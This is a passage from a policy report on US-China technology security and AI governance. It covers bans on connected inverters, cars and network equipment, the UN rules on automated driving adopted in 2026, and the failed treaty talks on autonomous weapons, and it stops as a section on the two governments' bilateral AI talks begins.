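| Records for a foreign investigation | One state may demand what another forbids a company to send | Real conflict |
| Independent review of regulators | Courts can overrule them in the US and EU, but not the party in China | Real conflict |

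Even when one country's requirements can be translated into another's, settling the difference takes work. For example, engineers could agree to simulate a traffic system with 400 junctions, block the cameras at 20 of them, and measure how long vehicles wait on each road and how soon the system returns to fixed signal timings. One country could require that return within 30 seconds and another within two minutes, and both could use the same test report.

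But governments also compete over who writes the test. NIST's *Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) SI Program* offers its expertise as a neutral convener, yet it also aims to make the United States preeminent in AI standards and to counter "adversaries' growing influence". Secrecy is another difficulty, because a list of faults that stop a city's traffic lights would help an attacker. The countries could reduce this risk by sharing the test procedure and keeping the results for their own systems private.

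## Restrictions on the rival's technology

A shared test is of little use for products that one country bans. The United States and China each keep some of the other's technology out of their infrastructure, mainly because modern equipment stays connected to its manufacturer after the sale. A solar inverter, for example, converts direct current from panels or batteries into alternating current for the grid, and it receives software updates over the internet. Anyone who can send those updates can also use one to switch the inverter off. The fear is that a government would order a manufacturer to do this in a crisis, such as a confrontation over Taiwan.

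Some equipment used abroad can be disabled from China. Reuters reported that someone in China disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere in November 2024, which led to a commercial dispute between two suppliers, Sol-Ark and Deye. In 2025 Ruter, Oslo's public transport authority, tested an electric bus made by the Chinese company Yutong. It found that Yutong could access the bus's battery and power controls for updates and diagnostics, and so could in theory stop the bus. Ruter found no sign that Yutong had misused this access.

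### Flaws, back doors and legal orders

Public arguments about foreign equipment often run together four problems that need different evidence.

| Problem | What it is | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw | A mistake that an intruder could exploit | Engineers can reproduce it |
| Undocumented capability | A function, such as a radio, that the manual leaves out | A teardown finds something absent from the documents |
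| Deliberate back door | Hidden access that someone built in on purpose | Design records, a witness, or proof that the builder or a government used it |
| Lawful order | A government makes a supplier use access it already has | The order itself, or a record of the supplier obeying it |

An unlisted radio may only mean that a manufacturer uses the same circuit board in several models. A secret password may be a back door, or a shortcut that an engineer forgot to remove after testing. Inspectors can therefore find unlisted radios and secret passwords far more easily than they can prove that someone put them there to do harm. They cannot detect future threats at all, because a later update can make harmless equipment harmful.

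Both China and the United States have laws that can compel companies to help their security agencies. Experts quoted in a Reuters report republished by TechCentral said China's laws give its government potential control over Chinese-made inverters on foreign grids. These laws are evidence that either government could order a supplier to help, but not that either has ordered one to sabotage anything.

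### Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon

American officials base much of their case on two sets of intrusions. In February 2024, security agencies from the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand described Volt Typhoon as a Chinese state-sponsored group. They said it had entered the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept access to some for at least five years. Many of these targets had little value for espionage, so the American agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt infrastructure in a crisis. The security company Dragos later reported that the group had spent more than 300 days inside the network of a small Massachusetts utility and taken information about the layout of its grid. No government has publicly attributed a power cut to Volt Typhoon, so its purpose remains a well-supported inference.

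Salt Typhoon's purpose was espionage. The FBI and CISA said in November 2024 that hackers linked to China had stolen call records from several telecommunications companies, intercepted the communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information about court-ordered wiretaps. In August 2025, agencies from 13 countries linked the activity to three Chinese companies that they said served China's military and security ministry. The FBI counted at least 200 affected American organisations.

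China denies responsibility for both. Its National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center claimed in 2024 that Volt Typhoon was a ransomware gang and that American agencies had invented the Chinese connection to win funding. The *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged the infrastructure attacks at a private meeting in Geneva. The sources described the remarks as ambiguous.

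China makes similar accusations against the United States. In October 2025 its Ministry of State Security accused the US National Security Agency (NSA) of breaking into the National Time Service Center, which keeps the standard time that communications, banking and power systems use. Outsiders have not confirmed this. NSA documents leaked by Edward Snowden provide stronger evidence of older operations, describing how the agency entered Huawei's servers and intercepted American network equipment in transit to add surveillance devices.

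A ban on Chinese suppliers would probably not have stopped Volt Typhoon or Salt Typhoon. The public advisories mostly list weaknesses in products from American and other non-Chinese companies. The intrusions are good evidence that China wants access to American networks, but not that it needs Chinese-made equipment to get it. The FCC withdrew the general security duty it had adopted in response to Salt Typhoon, then expanded its equipment bans.

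### The main measures

| Date | Country | Measure | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | US | FCC lists Huawei and ZTE equipment | Ends federal subsidies for it and, under a later rule, approvals of new models |
| October 2021 | China | Car-data rules | Keep important data in China unless a security review clears their export |
| May 2023 | China | Review of the US chipmaker Micron | Stops critical-infrastructure operators from buying its products |
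| March 2025 | US | Connected-vehicle rule takes effect | Bans certain Chinese and Russian software from model year 2027 and hardware from 2030 |
| December 2025 | US | FCC lists foreign-made drones | Blocks new models without an exemption |
| March 2026 | US | FCC lists foreign-made routers | Blocks new models without an exemption |
| July 2026 | US | FCC lists foreign-made inverters and mobile robots | Blocks new models without an exemption |
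| August 2026 | US | Executive order on the high-voltage grid | Lets the Energy Department ban equipment or order its removal |

The American vehicle rule covers software that drives a car and systems that connect it to outside networks. Engadget's *This government rule is the reason several foreign-made EVs are banned* explains that the government fears spying and, with driving software, remote control of the car. Carmakers must trace their supply chains and can apply for exemptions. Volvo obtained one but Polestar, which has the same Chinese parent company, did not, and neither the government nor Polestar has clearly explained the difference. According to AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026), Ford also had to apply because it builds the Lincoln Nautilus in China, where workers install connection software that comes from the United States.

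A future administration could repeal the rule, so carmakers want Congress to make it permanent. CollisionWeek's *Automakers Ask Congress to Ban Chinese Connected Vehicles Before Session Ends* (2026) reports that their main American association asked for this in September. On 2 December the sponsors announced that House and Senate leaders had agreed on a bill, which the House was due to consider the following week. The bill would leave existing cars on the road and have the Commerce Department study the risks of Chinese lidar, according to Land Line's *Cybersecurity concerns fuel OOIDA's support for Connected Vehicle bill* (2026). Negotiators had removed batteries from the ban but kept battery management systems in it, according to Politico reporting relayed in AutoSpies' *Want a $25,000 Chinese EV In Your Driveway?*.

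Kong (2026), in *China to make car connectivity mandatory as US moves to tighten ban*, meanwhile reports that China will require new cars with driver assistance to support continuous safety monitoring, data recording and remote management. American regulators treat remote management in Chinese cars as a threat, whereas Chinese regulators consider it a safety feature.

The FCC's early listings named particular companies, but its recent ones cover everything made abroad. An inverter made in Germany therefore falls under the same ban as one made in China. Companies can usually keep selling models the FCC has already approved, though Pillsbury (2026) notes a proposal to end imports of approved foreign drones that the government considers "military-grade".

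### What inspectors found in the inverters

The inverter dispute began in May 2025, when Reuters quoted two unnamed people who said American experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese inverters. One of them said experts had also found such devices, including cellular radios, in Chinese batteries. Neither would name the manufacturers or say how many devices had been found. The Chinese embassy accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security and smearing China.

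The Energy Department's laboratories then inspected about 30 inverters. Two differed from their documents, and the department judged both differences unintentional and harmless. Such differences can arise innocently because manufacturers often list only the features they have activated. pv magazine's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices* (2026) says the department advised owners to check their devices' connections and disable any they did not need.

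This result weakens the claim about back doors but does not disprove it. Even if the 30 inverters had been a random sample, finding no back doors would be consistent with almost 10 percent of all inverters having them, at 95 percent confidence. The inspection also could not show what a future update or order might do. According to a Reuters report by Groom, the department thought one compromised inverter was unlikely to affect the whole grid. It thought coordinated manipulation at many sites could do so, but would be harder to carry out.

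Governments still worry because the possible disruption is large. Experts told Reuters that control over 3 to 4 gigawatts could cause widespread disruption in Europe. An industry group estimates that Chinese-made inverters serve more than 200 gigawatts of solar capacity there, so an attacker would need to control about 2 percent of that capacity while the sun was shining. In the United States, manufacturers based in China supplied nearly half of the inverter market in 2024 and 2025, according to Wood Mackenzie figures in Money.it's *Cosa c'è dietro lo stop di Trump agli inverter stranieri*.

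The FCC (2026) added foreign-made inverters to its list on 28 July, six months after the Energy Department's report. The security agencies behind the decision cited both the danger that foreign firms could switch inverters off and the lack of a secure American supply. In a revised notice in August, the FCC (2026) limited the ban to inverters that work in parallel with the grid and clarified that it covers wired as well as wireless connections.

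The FCC's rules would have stopped manufacturers from changing the software in listed inverters that Americans already owned, leaving known flaws unrepaired. The FCC therefore allowed protective updates until at least January 2029, although these updates use the same connection that makes the inverters dangerous.

The White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), which Trump issued on 26 August, goes further than the FCC's ban because it can apply to equipment already in use. The order covers transformers, protective relays, industrial controllers and other equipment from countries under US arms embargoes, including China. The Energy Department can order owners to isolate or remove such equipment, but must first consider the effect on reliability and whether secure replacements are available. The implementing rules are due by 24 December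 2026, so the order's practical reach is still uncertain.

### China's restrictions

China relies more on purchasing reviews and informal instructions, so outsiders often learn less about its reasons. When the Cyberspace Administration stopped critical-infrastructure operators from buying Micron's products, it said the products posed serious security risks but published no technical findings. Chinese ministries have also steered government offices and state companies towards Chinese processors and software.

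In July 2025 the agency summoned Nvidia, the American chip designer, to explain alleged back doors in the H20, an AI chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors or remote off-switches. But American legislators had proposed requiring location tracking in exported chips, so even if the H20 had no back doors, China had reason to worry about what American law might later require. In November Reuters reported that China had told state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips, and had told those in the early stages of construction to remove any foreign ones.

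China has treated American cars less severely. In 2021 the military barred Teslas from some of its sites because of their cameras, and Tesla then began storing its Chinese data in Shanghai. In April 2024 China's car industry association said that Tesla's Shanghai-built models met the country's data rules, and the company said that local authorities had lifted restrictions on its cars. This is a rare case of local storage and testing restoring access, though Tesla's large Shanghai factory gave the government another reason to accommodate the company.

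### The chip-access rule of November 2026

The US Commerce Department released an interim rule on 16 November 2026, effective 19 November, that restricts remote use of American AI chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will use the chips to provide more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China or other embargoed countries. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule could slow a Chinese robotaxi company that rents computing abroad to improve its software, but it sets no safety requirements for AI in use.

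### What separation costs

The costs are clearest for equipment already in place. The FCC estimated that small American carriers would need about $5 billion to replace their Huawei and ZTE equipment. Congress initially provided $1.9 billion and did not approve the rest until December 2024, so some carriers kept using equipment that the government had declared a security risk.

For inverters, the immediate problem is supply. PV Tech's *US government bans foreign-produced inverters* (2026) projected that American factories would reach an annual capacity of 40 gigawatts by the end of 2026, less than the forecast for new large solar plants alone. Wood Mackenzie expects announced factories to bring capacity above 100 gigawatts by the end of 2027, but at higher prices, at least initially. Previously approved models can fill some of the gap. Chinese suppliers and their American customers have an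 interest in stressing the shortage and higher prices, but the evidence for the shortage does not depend on their claims.

Separation also reduces what engineers in the two countries can learn from each other. Suppose a learned controller in an inverter becomes unstable during a heat wave in Jiangsu. If Texas uses the same product, its grid operator has a reason to ask for the test results, and the manufacturer has a reason to repair both fleets. If Texas uses a different product, the fault cannot spread there, but engineers in Texas may not learn of the failure.

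Restrictions on a rival's technology also remove one reason for manufacturers to press for common rules. A Chinese carmaker shut out of the United States no longer saves money by using one crash recorder that satisfies both countries' regulators. Chinese and American companies still compete in other markets, however, and may want common rules there.

### Could inspection replace a ban?

Britain made the most serious attempt to let a distrusted supplier into its networks subject to inspection. In 2010 Huawei opened a centre near Oxford where security-cleared staff examined its equipment and source code, later overseen by a board led by Britain's cybersecurity agency. In 2019 the board reported that it could give only limited assurance, because the staff had found serious engineering flaws and could not confirm that the code they had inspected was the code running in British networks. The agency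 did not believe that the Chinese state had caused the flaws.

Britain nevertheless decided in July 2020 to remove Huawei from its 5G networks by the end of 2027. New American sanctions had cut Huawei off from the chip technology it relied on, and the agency said it could no longer vouch for the replacements. The centre could find flaws, but it could not keep a supplier acceptable after the supply chain changed. The government expected its restrictions on Huawei to delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion.

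TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, offered the United States a similar arrangement, in which the American company Oracle would store US users' data and review the app's code. The Justice Department told a court that the code ran to about 2 billion lines and that Oracle expected a review to take three years, during which the code would keep changing. Congress required a sale instead. China has also tried an adapted foreign product, a version of Windows 10 that Microsoft developed for Chinese government offices in 2017, but Beijing later favoured domestic systems.

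The American inverter ban has no comparable security test. Manufacturers can seek an exemption, but Stoel Rives' *It Happened* (2026) notes that they must disclose their supply chain and present a plan to manufacture in the United States. A code audit alone is not enough for approval. SunSpec, an industry group that certifies solar equipment, argues that established technical controls could reduce the risks and preserve trade. It has a commercial interest in certification, but its argument is reasonable when the risks are flaws and undocumented functions.

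The FCC also exempts an inverter as domestic if it is made in the United States and American components account for more than 65 percent of its component cost. A foreign communications module is cheap enough to fit within the remaining 35 percent, so this test does not by itself show who can control the inverter. Moving production to the United States does more to secure supply in a trade dispute than to prevent remote sabotage.

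Removing the supplier's remote access addresses the danger more directly. Lithuania passed a law in November 2024 that bars Chinese companies from remotely controlling solar, wind and battery installations above 100 kilowatts. Owners can still use Chinese hardware if a trusted operator controls it. Large utilities could also hold the keys that authorise updates, and test each update before releasing it in stages. A manufacturer given a hostile order could then not carry it out without the utility's approval, unless the hardware contained a hidden way around these controls.

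This arrangement would suit a large solar plant better than many small rooftop systems, whose owners cannot test updates. Trump's grid order could accommodate it, since the order lets the Energy Department approve equipment on the condition that protective measures are taken, and publish lists of approved products. Whether Chinese manufacturers could qualify depends on the department's rules, and a government worried about losing its supply in a crisis may still refuse them.

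## International bodies in which both countries already make rules

US and Chinese officials spent years writing common safety rules for driverless cars, although the United States bans Chinese driving software. They worked through the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in Geneva where governments agree on vehicle rules with advice from the car industry. The forum adopted the rules in June 2026. Diplomats discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva that November could not agree to use the word "negotiate", even after talking all night.

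### One text, two agreements

The forum administers two treaties with overlapping membership and put the same automated-driving rules into both. Of the two, only the 1998 agreement applies to the United States and China.

| | 1958 agreement | 1998 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China | Neither belongs | Both belong |
| Approvals | A country that applies a regulation accepts other parties' approvals under it | No country has to accept another's cars |
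| Effect of a new rule | Takes effect unless enough parties object within six months | Countries that voted for it must consider adopting it |
| Automated-driving text | UN Regulation No. 185, expected to take effect in January 2027 | Global technical regulation, established on 24 June 2026 |

The 1958 system suits Europe, where a government approves each model before sale. American manufacturers certify their own cars, so the United States has no government approval for another country to accept. CTV News reports that carmakers feared fragmented national rules would prevent a vehicle built for one market from being sold in others. The 1998 agreement only partly addresses this fear, because it can align two countries' rules without opening either market.

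### From proposal to vote

The forum set up a working party on automated vehicles in 2018, with China as a vice-chair. One group of experts studied what an automated car should be able to do, and another studied how to test it. A third group then turned their work into a regulation. Its six co-chairs came from Canada, China, the European Commission, Japan, Britain and the United States, and it held 11 hybrid and 24 online meetings in its last two years. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) credits China with leading the drafting of the core content and sharing test data. Xinhua is a state news agency with reason to stress China's part, but the list of co-chairs confirms that China's role was substantial.

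The working party approved a draft in January 2026. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, then invited public comments for 30 days. Its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) asked whether the tests were feasible and whether they conflicted with existing American standards. In March some passages were still in square brackets, which mark unsettled wording. In May the experts restored some agreed content that the draft had left out. They also discussed whether the definition of "other road user" should include animals. Some asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects, and the experts left the question for July.

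The vote on the 1998 version took place on 24 June. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), which reproduces the forum's session reports, lists 12 parties in favour, including the United States, China and Russia. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. Adoption required consensus, meaning that no party present and voting objected. Under UNECE's *Agreement On Global Technical Regulations For Wheeled Vehicles, Equipment And Parts* (1998), a country that objects must explain its objection in writing within 60 days, or it is counted as voting in favour.

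### What the rules require

The rules give manufacturers three connected duties. The central one, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, is to make a safety case showing that the car poses no unreasonable risk. Manufacturers must also run a safety management system, with internal and external audits, from the car's design until after its sale. Finally, they must monitor cars on the road, investigate safety problems and report them to the authorities.

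Suppose a company wants its cars to drive in rain at up to 60 kilometres an hour. It lists both conditions in the car's operational design domain, and claims in the safety case that the car can detect a cyclist in time to stop. Its evidence comes from simulation, track tests and road tests. A regulator may ask how the company knows that simulated rain affects the sensors as real rain does, and may demand more tests. If a car later brakes too late for a cyclist in a downpour, the company must investigate, report the incident and correct the claim. The car's data recorder should help the investigation, since the rules require it to store safety-related data in a standard format.

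The text sets no numerical thresholds. It says, for example, that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision", but not how many test miles or what error rate would prove this. A fixed test would be easier to enforce, but carmakers could more easily design cars just to pass it, and it could exclude technology not yet invented. Without a fixed test, two regulators could read the same safety case and reach opposite conclusions. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the car must at least match a competent human driver. This is as hard to prove under these rules as under China's national standard.

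### What each country has adopted

China published its mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, less than six weeks after the vote. It could do so because it had written the standard alongside the UN text. Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes three stages of assessment: a review of the company's safety management, a review of its documents, and confirmatory tests. Independent laboratories will carry out the tests. China has therefore kept the UN's general approach and added the prescribed tests that the UN text lacks.

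The United States had not adopted the regulation by early December. Sidley thought the country "almost certainly" would not copy the text into American law, partly because federal law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective. A rule that a car must pose no unreasonable risk is neither, so NHTSA would have to turn it into measurable tests. The agency's three-year data project is still at an early stage.

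By voting in favour, the United States accepted some duties. It must put the regulation through its own rule-making process and try to decide "expeditiously". If it declines to adopt it, it must give its reasons in writing. If it has not decided by 24 June 2027, it must file a progress report within 60 days and another every year after that. The agreement has no penalty for a country that decides slowly or declines to adopt a regulation.

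The regulation may still influence American practice. California already asks for a safety case, and a company that also sells abroad could reuse much of the same evidence. But a Chinese robotaxi that met every requirement of the UN regulation would still be illegal in the United States if its connection software came from China. The forum has extended the expert group's work by three years. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group is due to meet in The Hague on 7–11 December 2026, and its agenda includes cars driven by a single large neural network.

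### Aircraft, ships and telephone networks

Four other civil bodies make rules that affect AI in transport and communications. American and Chinese participants have roles in all of them.

| Body | Who decides | Do its rules bind? | Agreed so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | A council of 36 states, by a two-thirds vote for new standards | Yes, unless a state reports that its own rules differ | Standards for remotely piloted aircraft on international flights |
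| International Maritime Organization (IMO) | Member governments, usually by consensus | Only when a treaty makes a code mandatory | A timetable for an autonomous-ship code |
| 3GPP | Companies, through seven regional standards organisations | No, but equipment must follow them to connect | Ways for AI in mobile networks to exchange data |
| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | 194 member states | Its radio treaty does; its technical recommendations do not | A voluntary design for machine learning in networks |

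The United States and China both sit on the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). ICAO's standards for remotely piloted aircraft, most of which apply from November 2026, are written for aircraft that a licensed pilot controls remotely. They do not cover how to certify a machine-learning system that makes its own flight decisions, so the US, European and Chinese regulators (the FAA, EASA and the CAAC) still work on that question separately.

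In 2025, the IMO's safety committee decided to try a voluntary code for autonomous ships before a mandatory one. It planned to adopt the voluntary code in May 2026 and the mandatory code in July 2030, with the latter taking effect in 2032. Governments would therefore have several years of experience with the voluntary code before they must decide what to enforce. They have agreed that every autonomous ship must have a human master who is responsible for it but need not be on board.

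3GPP brings together engineers from rival companies such as Huawei and Qualcomm. Its recent specifications let base stations share the data and predictions that AI needs for saving energy or balancing traffic. The specifications cover what the equipment sends, and each company builds its own model. This makes agreement easier, but meeting the specifications does little to show that a model is safe. When the United States put Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019, some American companies became unsure whether they could discuss technology in meetings that Huawei attended. The Commerce Department changed its rules in June 2020 to let them take part, because their absence would have given Huawei more influence over the standards.

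At the ITU, governments have the final say, and political disputes are more common. Its 2019 recommendation on machine learning in networks caused little disagreement. In the same year, Huawei and other Chinese participants proposed a new design for the internet's basic protocols. American and European opponents said it would give governments more control over users. The proposal did not become a standard.

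### Consensus in the weapons talks

Countries need consensus both to make decisions under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) and to adopt vehicle regulations under the 1998 agreement, so consensus alone cannot explain why the vehicle forum produced a regulation and the weapons talks did not.

An expert group had been doing preparatory work for years. According to UNODA (2025), the UN's disarmament office, its mandate was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding what kind of instrument it would be. The draft under discussion in March 2026 called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to Al-Monitor (2026). The group's chairman already expected governments to miss the UN Secretary-General's 2026 deadline for a binding treaty.

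The experts argued about quality as well as timing. According to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, published by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, Austria warned that a poor definition adopted only to reach consensus could damage the discussion for decades. The United States replied that the experts could achieve both quality and consensus.

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, but weakened the text to reach agreement. RBC-Ukraine reports that American and Russian delegations spent about 15 hours amending it and removed a requirement for a person to check targets identified by AI before a strike. By August, more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty.

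### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that procedural disputes forced the cancellation of several formal meetings. Most of the bargaining took place in private. The fullest public account is Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Løvold favours a treaty and blames Russia and the United States for the outcome.

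| Time | Proposed task |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The main terms stand in square brackets, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to set out existing law |
| Friday night | A protocol, then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then one with "binding and non-binding elements" |
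| About 2:00 on Saturday | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Supporters of a treaty had given up the commitment to a binding protocol before the last dispute began, though the text at 2:00 still mentioned prohibitions. Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed.

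The word "elaborate" leaves room for a treaty. In 2019 the UN General Assembly, at Russia's initiative, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, which the Assembly adopted in 2024. But that committee knew from the start that it was writing a convention, while the weapons experts must produce an unspecified "instrument". They have two years and must also recommend its legal status, as Anews explains. The parties would then have to adopt the result by consensus.

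### Russia, the United States and China

Russia resisted hardest, according to accounts of the conference. Diplomats told *The Guardian*, as relayed by RBC-Ukraine, that the Russian delegation deliberately dragged out the talks. Løvold heard that the delegation's head claimed to have no instructions from Moscow allowing him to accept any kind of negotiations.

The American role is less clear. Løvold writes that the United States and Russia weakened the text together, while diplomats cited by *The Guardian* said the Americans were seeking wording everyone could accept. Both accounts may be right, since the Americans may have wanted an agreement, but a weak one. The United States opposed a binding treaty, and a Human Rights Watch adviser criticised an American proposal to spend five years agreeing a mandate. The American delegation also pointed out that Trump and Xi had just discussed human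 control of such weapons at Shenzhen.

Because Russia objected, other governments did not have to. South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany also preferred a non-binding agreement, according to RBC-Ukraine. Even without Russia, the United States or Israel might have vetoed what the majority wanted.

RBC-Ukraine counts China among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one. This fits China's earlier statements that it would support a binding instrument on "fully autonomous" lethal weapons when conditions are ripe, and that the CCW is the right place to discuss it. But China has not said what would make conditions ripe, and its five-trait definition would exempt most weapons that an army might want. When a General Assembly committee first voted on autonomous weapons, in 2023, China abstained and the United States voted in favour.

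China therefore seems to support a narrow ban but not to see it as urgent. The conference did not test this position, because Russia blocked the text before China had to accept or reject a binding rule that covered its own weapons.

### Progress or delay?

Anews reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The change in mandate supports her view a little, because the experts previously had to produce the elements of an instrument and now must produce the instrument itself by a deadline. The conference's Swiss president added that governments had needed more than ten years to get this far.

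The International Committee of the Red Cross saw the outcome as a missed opportunity. Campaigners had asked for much more. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), issued four days before the conference, called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. It accused some states of using the consensus rule to block progress. Stop Killer Robots warned afterwards that armies were already deploying the technology while governments were still discussing it.

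The critics have the stronger case. A deadline helps only if missing it has consequences, and a state that wants no treaty loses nothing if the experts fail in 2028. The mandate also gives that state another chance to object at each stage. Nakamitsu is right that the conference did not rule out a treaty, but the talks had not ruled one out for years and still produced none.

### The 163 states in New York

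In October 2026 the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved a resolution on autonomous weapons. The Red Cross described it as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument. Those states make up about 84 percent of the UN's members and outnumber the members of the CCW. The resolution is not binding, but opponents could not block it because the committee votes by majority.

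The United States had already begun opposing such resolutions. It voted for the committee's text on autonomous weapons in 2024 and against it in 2025.

The UN General Assembly could start treaty negotiations itself, and it can adopt a treaty without consensus. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus, and the Assembly adopted it by vote within a week. China abstained from the vote but joined the treaty in 2020. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it.

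A treaty without the main military powers could still change behaviour. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines made them unacceptable to many armies, although the United States, Russia and China did not join. But Al-Monitor reports that European countries have recently left the treaty because of threats from Russia. Their withdrawals suggest that governments find it hard to give up a weapon when a dangerous neighbour keeps it.

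### Declarations that cost less

Governments have also tried voluntary declarations. The Netherlands started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023, and the United States launched its own Political Declaration at the first summit.

| Text | Supporters | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 states | Signed | Signed |
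| Political Declaration, revised November 2023 | 58 states by late 2024 | Led it | Did not sign |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, September 2024 | 61 states at the summit | Signed | Did not sign |
| REAIM declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of 85 states attending | Did not sign | Did not sign |

Russia signed none of these texts. The text that both the United States and China supported was the vaguest. It called for governments to use military AI responsibly and to continue discussions.

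The Political Declaration is more specific. Its supporters agree to review new systems for compliance with the laws of war, have senior officials oversee high-risk uses, test systems throughout their life cycles, and train operators to recognise automation bias. They should also be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. These measures are sensible, but none requires a person to approve each target. They also largely restate American policy, so China would have been endorsing its rival's rules if it had joined.

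The Seoul blueprint included a pledge to keep people involved in actions that inform a decision to use nuclear weapons. Two months later in Lima, Xi accepted human control only over the decision itself. The blueprint's wider wording may therefore be one reason China did not sign it.

### Does cost explain the difference?

A common explanation is that civil bodies succeed because incompatible rules reduce sales and safety for everyone, while military rules require each side to give up an advantage over its rivals. As an invented example of the civil case, suppose that separate driving rules cost each country's carmakers $50 million in duplicate testing. A common rule based on Chinese practice would cost Chinese companies $30 million and American ones $40 million, and a rule based on American practice would reverse these amounts. Each government would argue for its own version, but both countries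 would be better off under either version than under separate rules, so neither would gain by leaving once they had agreed.

With weapons, the choice looks different. The table gives one country's gains and losses, and its rival faces the same choice.

| | Rival holds back | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| We hold back | 0 | −4 |
| We deploy | +3 | −1 |

Deploying is better for "us" in both columns, because 3 is more than 0 and −1 is more than −4. The rival reasons the same way, so both deploy and end up at −1, although each would have preferred 0. A promise to hold back does not help if either side can break it without being detected.

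The vehicle forum's record fits this explanation fairly well. *UN adopts first global standard for automated driving as China expands role* (Zhang, 2026) reports a Chinese expert's view that one set of rules could remove duplicate research and testing. The United States and China both voted for the text, even though they had largely closed their markets to each other's driving technology. They may have done so because their companies compete in other countries, where common rules remain useful. SAFE (2026), an American policy group, calls automated driving a key arena in the race to set AI standards, but countries that compete to shape a common standard still end up with one.

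Countries can fail to agree on civil subjects too, however. In October 2025 IMO members voted 57 to 49 to postpone a global carbon price on shipping, after the United States had threatened supporters with tariffs and visa restrictions. Shipowners would have gained from one worldwide rule instead of many, but the price would have cost some countries more than others. Agreement depends on how a rule divides its costs, so civil rules that divide them unevenly can fail as military ones do.

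Military rules can also succeed when a weapon offers little advantage. CCW members banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them widely, and the United States, China and Russia all joined the ban. Armies without blinding lasers still had many other ways to stop an enemy soldier, but giving up drones that keep working under jamming would be a much larger sacrifice.

Relative advantage does not explain the American reversal on voluntary texts. The United States signed the declaration at Seoul in 2024 and refused to sign the one at A Coruña in 2026, although neither would have required it to give up a weapon. The change of administration explains the reversal better, since the new administration distrusts international control of AI in general. Relative advantage also does not fully explain why China accepted the Dutch text of 2023 but not the American one of the same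 year. Beijing may care who leads an agreement as well as what it contains.

The two Geneva results are also more alike than they first appear. The vehicle regulation does not force the United States to change any rules. A government can vote for it, decline to adopt it and explain why, so a yes vote commits it to little. A state could also stay out of a weapons protocol, but the protocol would still put pressure on its allies and suppliers and give critics a legal standard to cite against it. Russia and the United States therefore have a reason to stop such a protocol even if they never intend to join.

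## The US-China talks on AI from 2024 to 2026

American and Chinese officials also discuss AI directly, outside UN bodies, where other governments' objections can delay work. They held one day of talks in Geneva in May 2024, and by November 2026 they had agreed to warn each other about AI incidents. The two governments published little of what they agreed and often gave different accounts of it.

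| Meeting | Result on AI | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, 14 May 2024 | An exchange of views | No second round before Biden left office |
| Lima, 16 November 2024 | The statement on human control of nuclear use | No clear restatement under Trump |
| Beijing, 13–15 May 2026 | Discussion of an official dialogue, but no formal decision | A first session in September |
| New York and Washington, 20–25 September 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel | Few public details by mid-November |
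| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | An unwritten understanding on military decisions | No public text by early December |

### From Geneva to Beijing

Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 to start government talks on AI. When their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. Each government published its own summary, and they issued no joint statement.

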